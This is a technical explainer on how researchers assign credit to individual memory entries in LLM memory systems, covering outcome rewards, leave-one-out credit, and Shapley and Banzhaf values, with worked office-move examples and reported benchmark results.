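# Crediting individual memory entries for an AI system's later task success

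## How memory writing is rewarded, and why one shared score is not enough

A large language model works from its *context window*, the limited text it can take in at once, and loses that text when the conversation ends unless another part of the system saves it. Developers therefore attach a *memory store*, text outside the model that persists between sessions and that the system can read later. A *session* is one interaction, such as a chat, and consists of turns, each a message and its reply. An *entry* is one item in the store that the system can retrieve, change or delete separately. Credit assignment for memory means working out how much one entry, or one decision to write an entry, contributed to a task that may come many sessions later. This matters most when developers train a model to write memory, because the credit they assign becomes the reward the model learns from.

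### A work assistant and its parts

Suppose an assistant helps an office manager organize a move to a new building. In session 2 she mentions that Priya, not the finance department, now approves the contract with the removal firm. In session 5 she mentions that the signing deadline is now June 14. In session 9 she asks who has to approve the contract and by when. By then neither fact is in the context window.

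*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines three components that determine whether the answer is right. The *writer* turns an interaction into changes to the memory store. The *retriever* selects the entries that bear on a later question. The *reader* is the model that receives those entries and answers. In the example, the writer had to save both facts in sessions 2 and 5 without knowing that anyone would ask about them. The retriever then has to find those two entries among perhaps hundreds, and the reader has to combine them. No retriever or reader can recover a fact that the writer left out, but saving everything raises cost, as Fei and colleagues note, and irrelevant entries interfere with retrieval.

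### Training the writer on a single answer

It is impractical to label the correct memory operation for every message, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the result. The writer samples its output with some randomness. It works through the same sessions several times and leaves a different memory store each time. The reader then attempts the later task with each store, and each attempt receives an *outcome reward*, one score for the success of the whole. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the outputs of above-average attempts become more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, the strength and direction of the push for attempt $i$ is its *advantage*:

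$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are over the group of attempts. In the basic form, the same $A_i$ applies to everything the writer produced in that attempt.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to memory, and later papers regularly compare their systems with it. Its writer, the Memory Manager, can add an entry, update one, delete one, or do nothing. In one example, a man says that he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and in a later session that he has adopted another named Scout. An untrained manager treated the second statement as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy. The trained manager updated the entry to cover both dogs. Its only training signal was a reward of 1 if a reader with fixed weights then gave an answer that exactly matched the reference, and 0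 otherwise.

The paper describes this loop at two scales. Its formulas treat one operation at a time, on a store that already has some content. Its training algorithm starts with an empty store, goes through all the turns of a dialogue choosing an operation at each step, and only then asks one question and updates the weights. A single score of 0 or 1 therefore credits every operation in the dialogue.

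Memory-R1's training questions come from LoCoMo, one of two benchmarks that most of this research uses. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which is built from long conversations between simulated people that human annotators checked and edited. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (word fragments) over up to 32 sessions. Memory researchers mostly use its question-answering task, where some questions need one fact and others need several facts or reasoning about dates.

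*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. The conversation histories are about 115,000 tokens long in the standard version and 1.5 million in the longer one. The questions test whether a system can extract a fact, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, account for changed information, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer.

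Yan and colleagues trained a small open model on 152 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark, and it scored 62.7 percent on that benchmark as graded by another language model. Mem0, a memory system without such training, scored 45.7 percent with the same underlying model. Part of that gain comes from better reading, since they also trained the reader in a separate stage. Still, a model can evidently learn something from a crude shared score.

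### How the score blurs

The office move example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the writer makes four attempts at the first eight sessions, and the answer in session 9 counts as correct only if it includes both the approver and the deadline. In some attempts, the writer also saves a useless remark about parking.

| Attempt | Saved approver | Saved deadline | Saved parking remark | Reward | Advantage |
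|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. In attempt 1, training reinforces the parking remark as much as the two useful entries. In attempt 2, the writer saved the approver correctly, but training discourages that entry because the writer forgot something else three sessions later.

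Over the four attempts, though, the errors partly cancel. Saving the approver gets a total of +1 (from +1, −1 and +1), while saving the parking remark gets a total of zero (from +1 and −1). The average push eventually points the right way, but only after many attempts.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate roughly, in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, that if $K$ operations each contribute to the outcome, and their contributions add up and vary independently, the signal-to-noise ratio for any one operation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. They measured about 37 operations per training episode. At that number, the ratio is about a sixth of what it would be for a single operation, and reaching the same precision takes 37 times as many attempts. Real entries overlap and depend on one another, so these figures give only an order of magnitude, as Jia and colleagues say of the formula.

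Ties make things worse, because when every attempt in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens easily with all-or-nothing scores. If each of eight attempts has a 90 percent chance of success, all eight succeed 43 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues scored each attempt on a whole quiz, which allows finer distinctions, but nearly half of their groups still tied.

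Another difficulty is specific to memory, because what the writer does in session 2 changes the store it starts from in session 5. In the table, attempts 3 and 4 both saved the deadline, perhaps in identical words, but attempt 3 was already going to fail because its store lacked the approver. The difference between their scores therefore doesn't measure how well the writer handled session 5. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) calls such comparisons unfair and adds a second set of attempts that all restart from the same saved store. In agents that also call tools and reason between writes, the outcome depends on those steps too, and *HiMPO* (2026) describes the resulting credit as causally entangled.

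In the Memory-R2 experiments, ordinary GRPO reached an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, of 46.6 on LoCoMo, and the version with restarts reached 49.7. The share of required evidence missing from the store fell from 10.2 to 6.7 percent. Better credit therefore brought a real but fairly modest improvement. Lengthening the training dialogues in stages, from 8 sessions to 16 to 32, mattered far more, as F1 dropped to 24.1 without it.

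### An entry's worth depends on the retriever and the reader

Even perfect bookkeeping would not give an entry a fixed value. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, crossed three ways of writing with three ways of retrieving and tested all nine combinations on 1,540 LoCoMo questions. The writer stored raw pieces of conversation three turns long, or facts that a model had extracted, or one summary per session. The retriever picked five entries by similarity of meaning, or by shared keywords, or by pooling both sets of candidates and having a model rerank them. The percentages of correct answers were:

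| What the writer stored | Similarity of meaning | Keywords | Pooled and reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

The averages in the bottom row span 20 points. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of the write strategy at 3 to 8 points. In their table, the write strategies lie more than 13 points apart under keyword retrieval, but the gap between the best and the worst is about 6 when averaged over the three retrievers. The order of the strategies matters more for credit. Summaries were the best thing to store under keyword retrieval and the worst under both other methods. Rewarding the writer for what worked would therefore have taught it to store different things depending on the retriever, which it does not control. In the office case, the entry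 "Priya approves the contract" may be very useful with a retriever that matches meaning but useless with a keyword search for "sign-off."

The experiment is too narrow to show that writing hardly matters. It used one model and one benchmark, and all three write strategies relied on fixed procedures or prompts rather than a trained writer. Memory-R2 did train the components that write memory, which raised F1 on LoCoMo from 30.6 to 49.7 with the reader held fixed.

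The score also depends on the reader. Wu and colleagues found that even when the system had retrieved exactly the right material, a better way of presenting it and taking notes on it raised accuracy by as much as 10 points. Developers therefore often freeze the reader while they train the writer. If both improve together, as Fei and colleagues point out, a better answer may reflect better reading of a store that is still incomplete. Freezing the reader removes that ambiguity, but the credit an entry earns is then specific to that reader, retriever and set of questions.

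### Noise, or reward for later sessions?

The shared score is crude, but it is worth keeping because it comes at the end and so reflects a write's later effects, provided the final tasks depend on them. Suppose that in session 2 the writer starts a list of who approves what instead of saving one line about Priya. The list takes more effort and may crowd out something useful that day. But the writer adds to it in sessions 4 and 7, and by session 9 the system can use it to answer questions that scattered notes would not. A score at the end of session 9 rewards the list, including the part of its value that came through those later additions. Scoring each entry only on its usefulness in the session where it was written would be much less noisy, but it would teach the writer not to start lists whose value comes later.

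Researchers can now divide credit for an outcome among individual memory entries in several ways. They can delete one entry and rerun the task, average an entry's contribution over many combinations of entries, or check the system's records to see which entries it retrieved when tasks succeeded. Each method might remove the reward for effects on later sessions along with the noise. Credit that leaves out some or all of those effects is *myopic*.

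The statement that a memory writer "plans ahead" can mean more than one thing. It can mean that training rewards the writer for later effects, which one can usually check by reading the reward formula and seeing which later tasks count. It can also mean that the writer behaves as if it were planning, choosing a write for its effect on later sessions even if it makes the current session go worse. Checking this requires comparing current and later results with and without the write. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which a trained writer kept some memory changes that worsened results on the current task but improved them on later ones.

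Neither the reward nor the behavior establishes that the model reasons internally about the future. The model might start a list of approvers because it predicted the question in session 9, or because training happened to reinforce the habit of starting such lists, and the text in the store would be the same either way. It is therefore safest to use the phrase *planning across sessions* only for the behavior.

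Rewarding a model for success in later sessions doesn't guarantee that it will learn to prepare for them. When 37 writes share one score, the incentive may be too weak for training to pick up. Finer credit could then make the model plan further ahead in practice without changing its objective. A model may also leave useful notes for later sessions without any such reward, because it learned from human text that people do.

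## Removing one entry and running the task again

The most direct way to find out what an entry contributed is to delete it and let the reader attempt the task again. If $M$ is the set of entries the reader received and $R(M)$ is its score on the task, the *leave-one-out credit* of entry $i$ is

$$D_i = R(M) - R(M \setminus \{i\})$$

where $M \setminus \{i\}$ is the same set without entry $i$. The credit is positive if the reader did better with the entry, negative if it did better without it, and zero if the deletion made no difference.

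In the office move, this corrects much of what the shared score got wrong. In attempt 1, where the writer saved everything, deleting the parking remark leaves the answer correct, so its credit is 1 − 1 = 0. Deleting the approver or the deadline makes the answer wrong, so each gets 1. In attempt 2, where the writer saved only the approver, the answer is wrong with or without that entry, so its credit is 0 instead of −1. Training would no longer discourage saving the entry, but it wouldn't encourage it either. Each entry requires one extra run, so a reader that receives five entries has to attempt each task six times.

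### Difference rewards

The method is older than language models. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied computer networks in which a separate learning program at each router decides where to send traffic. A program that learns from the speed of its own traffic ignores the delays it causes for others. A program that learns from the performance of the whole network can hardly detect its own effect among everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer therefore gave each program the difference between the network's actual performance and its performance with that program's contribution set to zero. They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, and had already described it in 1999 in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. Later work usually calls it a *difference reward* and writes it as *Analysing Congestion Problems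 in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the performance of the whole system, $z$ is what all the programs do, and $z_{-i}$ is the same with program $i$ removed. Leave-one-out credit is this formula with memory entries in place of programs.

In one of Wolpert and Tumer's small examples, two routers each have one packet to send. A shared link has a total cost of $x^3$ when $x$ packets use it, and each router also has a private link with a cost of 2. A single packet has a lower cost on the shared link, at 1, but if both routers choose it, the total is 8, compared with 4 if both use their private links. Removing one packet would reduce the shared link's cost from 8 to 1, so that packet's difference reward is $-7$, and its router learns to prefer the private link.

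Difference rewards remove much of the noise that comes from other programs' behavior, and they keep each program's reward aligned with the system's. If the subtracted term doesn't depend on what program $i$ does, any change in its behavior that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives the general version, in which the subtracted term can be any quantity that the program's choice doesn't affect.

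That condition is hard to meet for memory because an entry from session 2 can influence what the writer saves in session 4. Deleting only the first entry leaves the second in place, so the subtracted score still depends on the original decision to write. Wolpert and Tumer handled this by setting to zero everything the program's action would later affect, which they called its *effect set*. Plain leave-one-out credit doesn't do this, so their guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a memory writer.

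In other respects, the method suits memory well. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that computing a difference reward requires either the complete reward function or a resettable simulator, and that it is often unclear which default action should replace the real one. A memory store is text, so a developer can copy it, delete an entry and run the task again, and leaving the entry out is a natural default. The difficulty returns when the task changes something outside the store, such as a website, because the developer has to reset that too.

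### What has to stay the same

The difference between two runs measures the effect of the entry only if nothing else differs. The reader, its instructions and the task have to be the same. The remaining entries should keep their wording and order, since a model can respond differently to the same text in a different position. Even then, deleting an entry shortens the prompt and moves up whatever came after it, so the credit includes any effect of those changes.

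Randomness is harder to control. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the random seed and had their model always choose the most likely next token, yet repeated runs still gave different results on up to 6 percent of tasks. They traced this to tiny numerical differences on the graphics processors, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. A single pair of runs can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the entry, so averaging over repeated pairs gives a more reliable estimate of its effect.

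A different problem arises if the retriever always gives the reader the same number of entries, say six. If a developer deletes one of them from the store and runs the whole system again, the retriever fills the empty slot with the entry that ranked seventh. The comparison is then between the deleted entry and its replacement, which may be a near-copy, an irrelevant remark or an outdated fact that misleads the reader. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how changing the entries can affect the answers. When randomly drawn entries displaced some of the six highest-ranked ones, answers got worse on 10 of 30 LongMemEval questions, improved on 14 and stayed the same on 6.

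The usual solution is to save the list of retrieved entries and delete from that list, without running the retriever again. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this before measuring anything. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that unrestricted reruns mixed the effect of editing an entry with the effect of retrieving different ones. With retrieval held fixed, the difference between repairing and corrupting entries showed up on the problems where the reader had received an edited entry.

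Letting the retriever run again is the right test for deciding whether to delete an entry from the store permanently, because the live system would also fill the empty slot. Holding the rest of the list fixed is the right test of what the entry did for the reader on this occasion. The two tests can give very different numbers for the same entry.

### When entries overlap or depend on each other

Suppose the office assistant's store contains three entries:

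- A: "Priya approves the removal contract."
- B: "Contract sign-off has moved from finance to Priya."
- C: "The signing deadline is June 14."

The manager asks who has to approve the contract and by when. The reader succeeds with probability 0.8 if it has C and at least one of A and B, and otherwise with probability 0.2. With all three entries, memory therefore raises the chance of success by 0.6. Three ways of testing the entries one at a time give these credits:

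| Test | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each from A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Add each to an empty memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove each from A and C only | 0.6 | not present | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In the first row, A and B get zero credit because the task succeeds as often with either one alone as with both. This is *redundancy*, and it means that an entry with zero credit may still be useful. A developer who deleted every zero-credit entry at once would remove both A and B, and the chance of success would fall to 0.2. Deleting one entry and measuring again before deciding about the next would avoid that, since A's credit rises to 0.6 once B is gone.

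Redundant evidence is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions about long illustrated documents and marked every place that stated each fact needed for the answer. In about a fifth of the test questions from one benchmark, the fact also appeared somewhere that the benchmark's own annotations had missed. For questions with such copies that a model had answered correctly, they hid either the location the benchmark had annotated or every location. Across four models, 41 to 56 percent of the answers stayed correct when only the benchmark's location was hidden but became wrong when every location was. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and documents aren't memory stores, but a store that grows over months of conversation has many chances to collect the same fact twice.

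Hiding one copy of a fact only tests whether that copy is necessary, so testing whether the answer depends on the fact means hiding every copy. In the office example, removing A and B together gives the pair a credit of 0.6. Removing them together requires knowing which entries are copies, and it still doesn't show which one the reader used.

Removing one entry at a time can miss harmful entries in the same way. Suppose two old entries both list finance as the department that approves contracts, and either is enough to cause a wrong answer. Deleting one leaves the answer wrong, so both get zero credit and neither looks harmful. Yang and colleagues prove this for any two entries that can substitute for each other in causing a failure. Their method, which averages over many combinations of entries, restored the correct result in 82.3 percent of the tasks they tested, 25.5 percentage points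 more than leave-one-out.

The last row of the table shows *complementarity*. Without B in the store, the answer needs both A and C, so removing either one eliminates the full gain of 0.6. Each credit correctly measures the effect of removing that entry alone. But the two add up to 1.2, twice what memory contributed, because the method counts the same gain once for each entry it depends on.

This matters if a developer rewards a writer with the total of its entries' leave-one-out credits. One entry that gives both the approver and the deadline would earn 0.6. The same facts in two separate entries would earn 1.2, so the writer would learn to split its notes even though the answers got no better. Redundancy lowers the total. If the writer has saved A and C and then adds B, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.6. That discourages duplicates, which is welcome, but it does so by removing the credit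 for A, which was sensible to save at the time. Shapley values avoid the mismatch in the totals because they always add up to the overall gain.

Testing each entry against an empty memory fails in a different way, because it misses information that only helps in combination. In the example it gives every entry zero, since no single entry is enough for the answer. It can, however, credit duplicated information. If the manager had asked only who approves the contract, A and B would each have been enough alone, and both would have received full credit for the same fact.

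Leave-one-out has also given inaccurate credit in research on teams of language models that divide up a task. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that it gave a member no credit when the others could cover that member's work. It also underestimated the most important contributors when members had complementary roles. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the task combines the contributions, and complementary work doesn't always receive too much credit.

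In the same example, A's credit also depends on whether the retriever runs again after A is deleted. Suppose the reader has room for only two entries and the retriever picks A and C. If the retriever doesn't run again, deleting A lowers success from 0.8 to 0.2, so A's credit is 0.6. If it does, B takes the empty slot and success stays at 0.8, so A's credit is 0.

### MemCredit: learning which memories matter for the next action

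Guo and colleagues used deletion to decide what an AI agent, a model that acts step by step, should see before each action. The memories are short records from earlier in the interaction, such as a constraint the user set or an action that failed. They worked with two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent carries out household tasks through text commands, and in WebShop, it searches an online store for a product that meets a description.

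To measure one memory's effect, the researchers restored the environment to a saved state and ran the agent's next decision twice, with prompts that were identical except that only one included the memory. In some comparisons the memory was alone, and in others randomly chosen memories filled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the remaining space. Varying the other memories is meant to deal with redundancy. For example, entry A might have no effect when B and C are present but a large effect when only C is. A method given both cases can learn that A's value depends on the other entries in the context.

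The main results came from 1,041 such comparisons on 45 ALFWorld tasks. In 86.9 percent of them, the memory made no measurable difference. The average credit was 0.054 overall, 0.176 when the agent had just failed at something, and 0.029 otherwise. The overall correlation between a memory's credit and its relevance, meaning its similarity to the current situation, was essentially zero (−0.011), but it was −0.191 in a set of 11 intensively studied tasks and +0.135 in a broader set of 44. Relevance is evidently an unreliable guide to usefulness in this setting, though the data don't rule out a weak connection.

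Memories counted in the 86.9 percent figure may still be useful. For these summary statistics, Guo and colleagues removed one memory from the full set of candidates, so a useful memory could get no credit if another contained the same information. The scoring was also coarse. An action scored +1 if it completed the task at that step, −1 if it was impossible or repeated an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise. A memory that led the agent to a better but still unfinished position would therefore get no credit. The method's formula allows scores over many steps, but the experiments used only one step. Guo and colleagues also ran each comparison only once, so some of the nonzero credits may be noise.

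Running the agent twice for every memory would be too slow in normal use, so Guo and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict the credit from information available before the action. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.744 at identifying useful memories, while a version that used only relevance and age scored 0.483. The full system collects candidates by relevance, then adds memories one at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted credit per token and recalculating after each choice.

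On 134 new ALFWorld tasks, with room for 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.6 percent within 50 steps. It completed 65.7 percent with BM25, a standard keyword search, and 82.8 percent with MemArbiter, a system that selects memories by predefined signals. With room for 750 tokens, it completed 90.3 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for BM25 and 85.8 percent for MemArbiter. On 200 WebShop tasks, its average score was 0.612, compared with 0.407 for BM25 and 0.586 for MemArbiter. It used 152 tokens of memory per decision on those tasks, compared with 597 for BM25 and 428 for MemArbiter.

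The advantage over keyword search is large, but the advantage over MemArbiter at 500 tokens is five tasks out of 134. That smaller gap is weak evidence, because Guo and colleagues found that the overall success rate can vary by up to 3 points between identical runs. The results also depend somewhat on the model that chooses the actions. When Guo and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, keyword search was slightly ahead at the 50-step limit.

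Adding memories one at a time works better for redundant memories than for memories that are useful only together. Once A is in the context, the predicted credit of B can fall, because the statistical model accounts for overlapping words. But in the office example, A, B and C each have a credit of zero when the context is empty. The system adds only memories whose predicted credit is above a threshold of zero or more, so if its predictions were exactly right, it would add none of them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss such combinations.

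### BEAM: deletion compared with isolated testing

In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion with isolated testing more directly. Their system, BEAM, works through a long series of problems in mathematics, science, philosophy and programming. Its memories are general lessons from earlier attempts, such as a method that worked or a mistake to check for. After each problem, the researchers remove the retrieved memories one at a time and run the problem again. Each run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. A memory's credit is the difference between the scores with and without it, so it is 1, 0 or −1.

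They don't use that credit alone. A second model learns to predict how useful each memory will be for a given problem, and it trains on the target

$$y_i = \lambda\,\frac{1 + D_i}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R(M) + \bar{R}_i}{2}$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is the average score of the reruns that kept memory $i$ and removed a different one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is leave-one-out credit on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part rewards a memory for being present when the system succeeds, whether or not it was needed.

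The second part gives redundant entries some credit, but it can't distinguish them from irrelevant ones. Suppose the reader receives A, B, C and the parking remark, and succeeds exactly when it has C and at least one of A and B. With $\lambda$ at one half, C gets a target of 1. A, B and the parking remark each get 0.67, because removing any one of them leaves the answer correct.

Xu and colleagues replaced leave-one-out with a version that gave the reader each memory alone and measured the improvement over no memory. This version did worse on all three benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science, philosophy and a broad set of very difficult questions. They attribute the difference to interactions between memories that isolated testing can't detect, and the office example shows how that could happen. The experiment supports leave-one-out over isolated testing for this kind of memory.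 It doesn't show that leave-one-out handles redundancy well, because it included no comparison with a method that does.

The complete BEAM system averaged 53.4 percent over five benchmarks with one model and 54.6 percent with another, 3.9 and 2.4 points above the best competing memory system for each model. Credit assignment accounts for only part of that gain, because BEAM also condenses the selected memories into advice for the current problem and generates several answers, from which a judge picks the best.

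In both projects, the credit affects only which existing memories the reader sees. Training changes only the separate models that predict usefulness, so the models that act and answer keep their original weights. BEAM writes new memories after each problem, but its instructions for writing them are fixed. Neither project therefore tests how a writer would change its behavior if leave-one-out credit were its reward.

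## Sharing credit among entries with Shapley values

Leave-one-out testing measures an entry's effect when all the other entries are present, and isolated testing measures it when none are. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide what a group achieves together, also covers the combinations in between.

Imagine that the reader receives the entries one at a time in a random order and attempts the task after each addition. An entry's contribution in that order is the change in the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders. In the office example, where the answer needs C and either A or B, there are six possible orders:

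| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In each order, the entry that completes the answer gets the whole gain. C completes it in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. The three entries' average gains add up to 0.6, which is memory's total contribution.

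If $R(S)$ is the reader's average score when it receives the set of entries $S$, and $M$ is the full set of $n$ entries, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the entries in $S$ arrive before entry $i$ in a random order.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions listed in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026). *Efficiency* means that the values add up to the total gain from memory, $R(M) - R(\emptyset)$. *Symmetry* means that two entries that would contribute equally to every combination, such as A and B, get the same value. *Null player* means that an entry that never changes the score gets zero. *Additivity* means that an entry's value for the combined score on two tasks is the sum of its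 values for each, so a developer can add or average values over many tasks.

These conditions fix some of the problems with removing entries one at a time. When the store contains only A and C, each gets 0.3 instead of 0.6, so the total no longer counts the same gain twice. The parking remark gets zero while A and B get 0.1, whereas BEAM's training target gave all three the same score. But the Shapley value divides a gain, and 0.1 isn't the effect of any actual change to the store, so a developer who wants to know what a deletion would do still has to test it.

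### The Banzhaf value

Random orders give some combinations more weight than others. In a third of the orders A arrives first, and in another third it arrives last, but it arrives just after B alone or just after C alone in only a sixth each. The *Banzhaf value* gives every combination the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)\bigr]$$

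Adding A raises the score in one of four combinations, when C is present and B is not, so its Banzhaf value is 0.15. B also gets 0.15. C raises the score in three of the four, so it gets 0.45. The total is 0.75, which is more than memory contributed, so the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) describes the Banzhaf value as one of several alternatives designed to rank data for selection, and the Shapley value as important where the numbers determine fair compensation.

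The Banzhaf value is less sensitive to noise because it weights all comparisons equally. With four entries, the Shapley formula puts half its weight on two of the eight comparisons, those where the entry arrives first or last. If a developer runs each of the 16 combinations once, with independent random errors of the same size, a Shapley estimate has a third more variance than a Banzhaf estimate from the same runs.

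### The cost of testing combinations

Calculating either value exactly requires a score for every combination of entries, so $n$ entries require $2^n$ runs. Five entries need 32 runs and 20 entries need more than a million, compared with 6 and 21 for leave-one-out. A deployed system's records rarely supply all these scores because, as Behnam points out, Shapley methods need outcomes for sets of memories that the system never retrieved together.

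Much of the current work builds on *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), which introduced *Data Shapley*, a method for valuing training data. The method scores a subset of the data by the performance of a model trained on it. To avoid training a model on every possible subset, Ghorbani and Zou added data points one at a time in random orders and averaged the change in score from adding each point. They stopped partway through an order once the score was close to that of the full data set, and counted the remaining contributions as zero.

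They tested the values by searching for wrongly labeled examples in three data sets, starting with the least valuable data. With Shapley values, they found the errors in the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for one of the three models but was about as good as random inspection for the other two.

Drawing random orders works for memory too, but stopping early is riskier. Ghorbani and Zou could rely on each new data point mattering less as the training set grows. A memory entry can overturn an answer however many entries came before it. Suppose the score has already reached its final level, the next entry misleads the reader, and the one after that corrects the mistake. A method that stopped early would give both entries zero credit for that order.

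The number of orders needed grows slowly with the number of entries. Yang and colleagues show that if scores lie between 0 and 1, then

$$L \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

random orders keep all $n$ estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the exact values with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 20 entries, an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, that means about 1,340 orders, or roughly 26,000 runs instead of a million. For five entries it means about 1,060 orders, which is pointless when 32 runs give the exact answer. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer orders are often enough. It doesn't cover randomness in the reader's answers, which adds a separate error.

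Grouping similar items reduces the computation further. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) treat documents with similar meanings as a single item, calculate Shapley values for the groups, and divide each group's value equally among its members. Eight documents in three groups require 8 combinations instead of 256. In the office example, A and B would form one group and C another. Each group would get 0.3, so A and B would get 0.15 each. The total is still right, but C gets 0.3 instead of its exact value of 0.4.

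### Hiding, keeping and ranking entries

MeClear uses Shapley values to find harmful entries that mask one another. It runs leave-one-out first, but only as a diagnostic, and then estimates a Shapley value for every retrieved entry from 16 random orders. Any entry with a value below −0.05 is a suspect. The system hides the worst suspect from the reader, then the worst two, and so on, rerunning the task each time. It keeps the smallest removal that gives the largest improvement and a correct answer. The store doesn't change, because an entry that harms one answer may help with another.

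Yang and colleagues tested this on 745 cases that they made by adding false entries to memories of LoCoMo conversations. In the 375 cases with one false entry that contradicted the truth, leave-one-out restored the correct answer 87.2 percent of the time and MeClear 89.6 percent. In the 285 cases with two interchangeable false entries, leave-one-out restored it 6.3 percent of the time and MeClear 68.4 percent. Almost all of MeClear's advantage therefore comes from the cases with interchangeable entries.

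Yang and colleagues kept such a pair only if either entry alone was enough to cause the failure, so leave-one-out was bound to do badly. The experiment shows how much the blind spot matters when it occurs, but not how often it occurs in ordinary memory stores. ContextCite offers an alternative to Shapley values. It fits a simple additive model to the results of many random removals, and it restored the correct answer in 81.5 percent of all cases, less than a percentage point below MeClear.

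*MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to decide what to store. The system splits past conversations into single sentences and groups these into summaries. A small model answers the user's question with different subsets of this material, and another model grades the answers. The system samples subsets of each size to estimate the values, then keeps whatever scores above a threshold the user can adjust.

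Deleting entries below a fixed threshold is risky with Shapley values because copies share the credit for a fact. In the office example, a threshold of 0.15 would delete both A and B, and C would then be useless. MemLens merges very similar material when adding it to the store, which should make this problem rarer. Wei and colleagues demonstrated the system on more than 2,000 simulated tutoring conversations about databases, with 500 test questions. They report a better balance of answer quality, speed and cost but give no figures in the text. MemLens is therefore stronger evidence that such a system can be built than that it improves answers.

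*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to rules that a model learned from earlier problems. The system answers science and mathematics questions that involve images. Its memory contains solved examples and general if-then rules, such as a reminder to calculate a quantity for every item in a chart instead of estimating by eye. For each training problem, the researchers ran the model with no rules, with all the rules for that type of problem, and with random subsets of those rules. They averaged each rule's Shapley value over many problems and used the average, together with similarity, to choose rules for new questions.

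The calculation counts every untested subset as a failure, so it can assign credit to rules that have no effect. Suppose the model always solves a problem, whichever of three rules it is given, and the researchers test only no rules, all three rules and the first rule alone. The first rule then gets 1/3 and the others get −1/6 each, although all three should get zero. Because the tested subsets are chosen at random, such errors should largely cancel over many problems.

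With Gemini 3 Flash, adding Shapley values to similarity raised accuracy by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, while memory as a whole raised it by 5.4, 2.3 and 8.1 points. Credit assignment was therefore a small part of the benefit. Wang and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out in place of Shapley values, so a rule that takes less computation might have done as well. They also acknowledge that, as in MemCredit, some of the credit may be noise.

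### Separating an entry's effect from luck

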